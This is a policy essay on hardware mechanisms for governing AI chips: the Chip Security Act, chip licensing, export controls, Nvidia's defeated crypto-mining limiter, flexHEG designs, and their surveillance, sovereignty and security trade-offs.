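The bill closest to passing in the United States, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are rather than what they do. It would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether smugglers have diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

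*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give exporters a year from the day it became law to secure their chips. The Commerce Department could accept inspections, location signals or some other method. It would have two years from the same date to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not become compulsory for four years. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the measure in its annual defence bill, with the final text due in December.

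Checking a chip's location is relatively easy. One method times how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server, which puts an upper limit on the distance between them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that only this method and physical inspection met his team's standards, and that signal timing was the better value. The team was looking for ways to catch smugglers, who by one estimate took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. But a chip that is where it should be can still be used to fine-tune a model, and the bill wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

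Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, wants to go further. In 2025 Reuters reported that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would bring something like RAND's offline licensing into law. The government would control who uses an advanced GPU, but licence holders could fine-tune models freely unless the licence also restricted what they used the chip for.

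Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of what is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and the conversation was about tracking, which is much simpler than enforcing rules on what a chip runs.

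None of these measures treats inference chips as safer. US export controls define the chips they cover mainly by performance, so they can apply to a fast inference chip as well as a fast training chip. The October 2023 version is stricter on chips sold for data centres than on others, which lets many gaming cards through. Being good at inference has even counted against a chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with its computing speed below the limit, but its fast memory made it well suited to running models, and in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export it. The government allowed sales again later that year. Export law therefore gives manufacturers no obvious reward for building a chip that can't fine-tune models.

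Stronger mechanisms have also lost one possible source of demand. Petrie and colleagues expected the Biden administration's AI diffusion rules to create a market for secure chips, because the rules set strict security conditions on foreign data centres that ran the most advanced models. Fortune reported in 2025 that President Trump had decided to cancel the rules.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

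Nvidia has tried to stop a popular chip from doing one kind of work. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find them. Nvidia released its GeForce RTX 3060 that February with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, and offered miners a separate range of cards. The company said that a secure exchange between the chip, its built-in software and the driver on the user's computer would stop anyone removing the limit.

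The limiter worked for about three weeks, until Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060. Nvidia added a revised limiter to several other cards that spring, but by August mining programs could run those cards at about 70% of their normal speed, and by May 2022 at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

The episode is a useful warning, and most of the differences between mining and fine-tuning make fine-tuning harder to limit. Ethereum mining ran one fixed calculation with a recognisable pattern, while fine-tuning looks much like other AI work. Halving a miner's speed could wipe out the profit, which was the only reason to mine, whereas the 64-example fine-tune would take less than four minutes longer at half speed. Miners had more money at stake than most people who want to strip a model's safeguards, so fewer people might work on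 defeating a fine-tuning limit, but only one of them would have to succeed.

An approved list of models would avoid the limiter's main technical weakness. Nvidia's limiter was designed to detect one forbidden job and allow everything else, whereas a chip with an approved list would block anything not on it. A mistake like the one that lifted the first limit could still defeat the list. Nvidia's cards accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia, and if an authority accidentally signed the wrong model, every chip that trusted its signature would accept that model too.

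### Surveillance and control

A chip that checks what its owner is doing could report it to somebody else. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity, and companies worry about their trade secrets. The flexHEG design tries to limit these risks. Its guarantee processor would check locally whether the rules were being followed and reveal only a short conclusion, and anyone could inspect the processor's design for hidden ways of sending data out.

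Owners' privacy might not last, because it would depend on whoever controls the updates. In Dalrymple's original idea, no authority would need to know who owned each chip, and permanent limits on future rules would stop anyone from adding surveillance later. Petrie and colleagues conclude that neither is realistic at first. Early devices would need occasional inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations, and nobody yet knows how to define a forbidden update precisely enough for a chip to reject it.

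The same people would have a good deal of power over what owners could run. If a chip needs a licence for general use, whoever controls the licence can in effect switch the chip off remotely. O'Gara and colleagues see a commercial benefit for chip companies, which could enforce their terms of service and stop customers from using cheap gaming cards in data centres, though customers might object. A company that influenced a list of approved models could also delay competitors' models or keep them off the list, and describe the decision as a safety measure.

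Petrie and colleagues propose to spread this power out. Several major governments would have to approve each rule, and chip owners would always be guaranteed some basic uses. They also note that flexHEG devices can verify claims without enforcing anything, which gives governments no new means of coercion. But a device that only verifies can't stop someone fine-tuning a model. It could provide evidence afterwards, but only if its owner agreed to share the records or a government compelled them to.

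### Countries that rely on open-weight models

Many countries have few advanced chips and no frontier developer. Open-weight models let their companies and universities adapt good AI to local languages and needs without asking a foreign supplier. A rule that kept the strongest weights inside protected chips would prevent this for new models, and an approved list might restrict the models they already use. The chips would mostly come from the United States and its allies, and Ansari expects importing countries to resist giving foreigners the power to disable their chips. He considers remote disablement politically speculative even if engineers can make it work.

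Proponents reply that the alternative may be worse. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it would have less reason to stop selling them to countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. Controlled deployment could also give a country lasting, private use of a powerful model that the developer would otherwise keep in its own data centres.

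A sealed model could be a real improvement for a country that has no access to frontier models, but it is a poor substitute for open weights in a country that already builds on them. Its users have to accept the languages and subjects its developer chose to support, and they would need somebody else's permission for any adapter. An agreement could let each country sign adapters for its own use, but then every country's signing authority would have to be honest and competent at spotting harmful adapters.

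### New weak points

A mechanism that can shut down a chip is itself a target for attack. Somebody who stole the key for signing licences could keep smuggled chips running, and a hostile government that gained control of the licensing service could halt another country's data centres by withholding licences. The flexHEG design would keep tamper detection separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger a chip's self-destruction remotely. This separation wouldn't prevent someone from stopping chips by withholding their licences.

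Countries might also suspect one another of planting weaknesses in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival groups of countries could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs ever differed. Neither group could then use a secret flaw in its own processor without the other noticing. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the security cost from perhaps 5% of the system to 10%, which they consider bearable. An accidental fault in either processor could also lock the chip.

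These risks may be worth taking to guard against a frontier training run that several governments already fear, but they are harder to justify if the only aim is to prevent fine-tuning. The restriction would have to cover nearly every capable chip, including the gaming cards that the designers would exempt, and all the owners of those chips would face a new way of losing service. Copies of today's open-weight models would still run on the unrestricted hardware that people already have.
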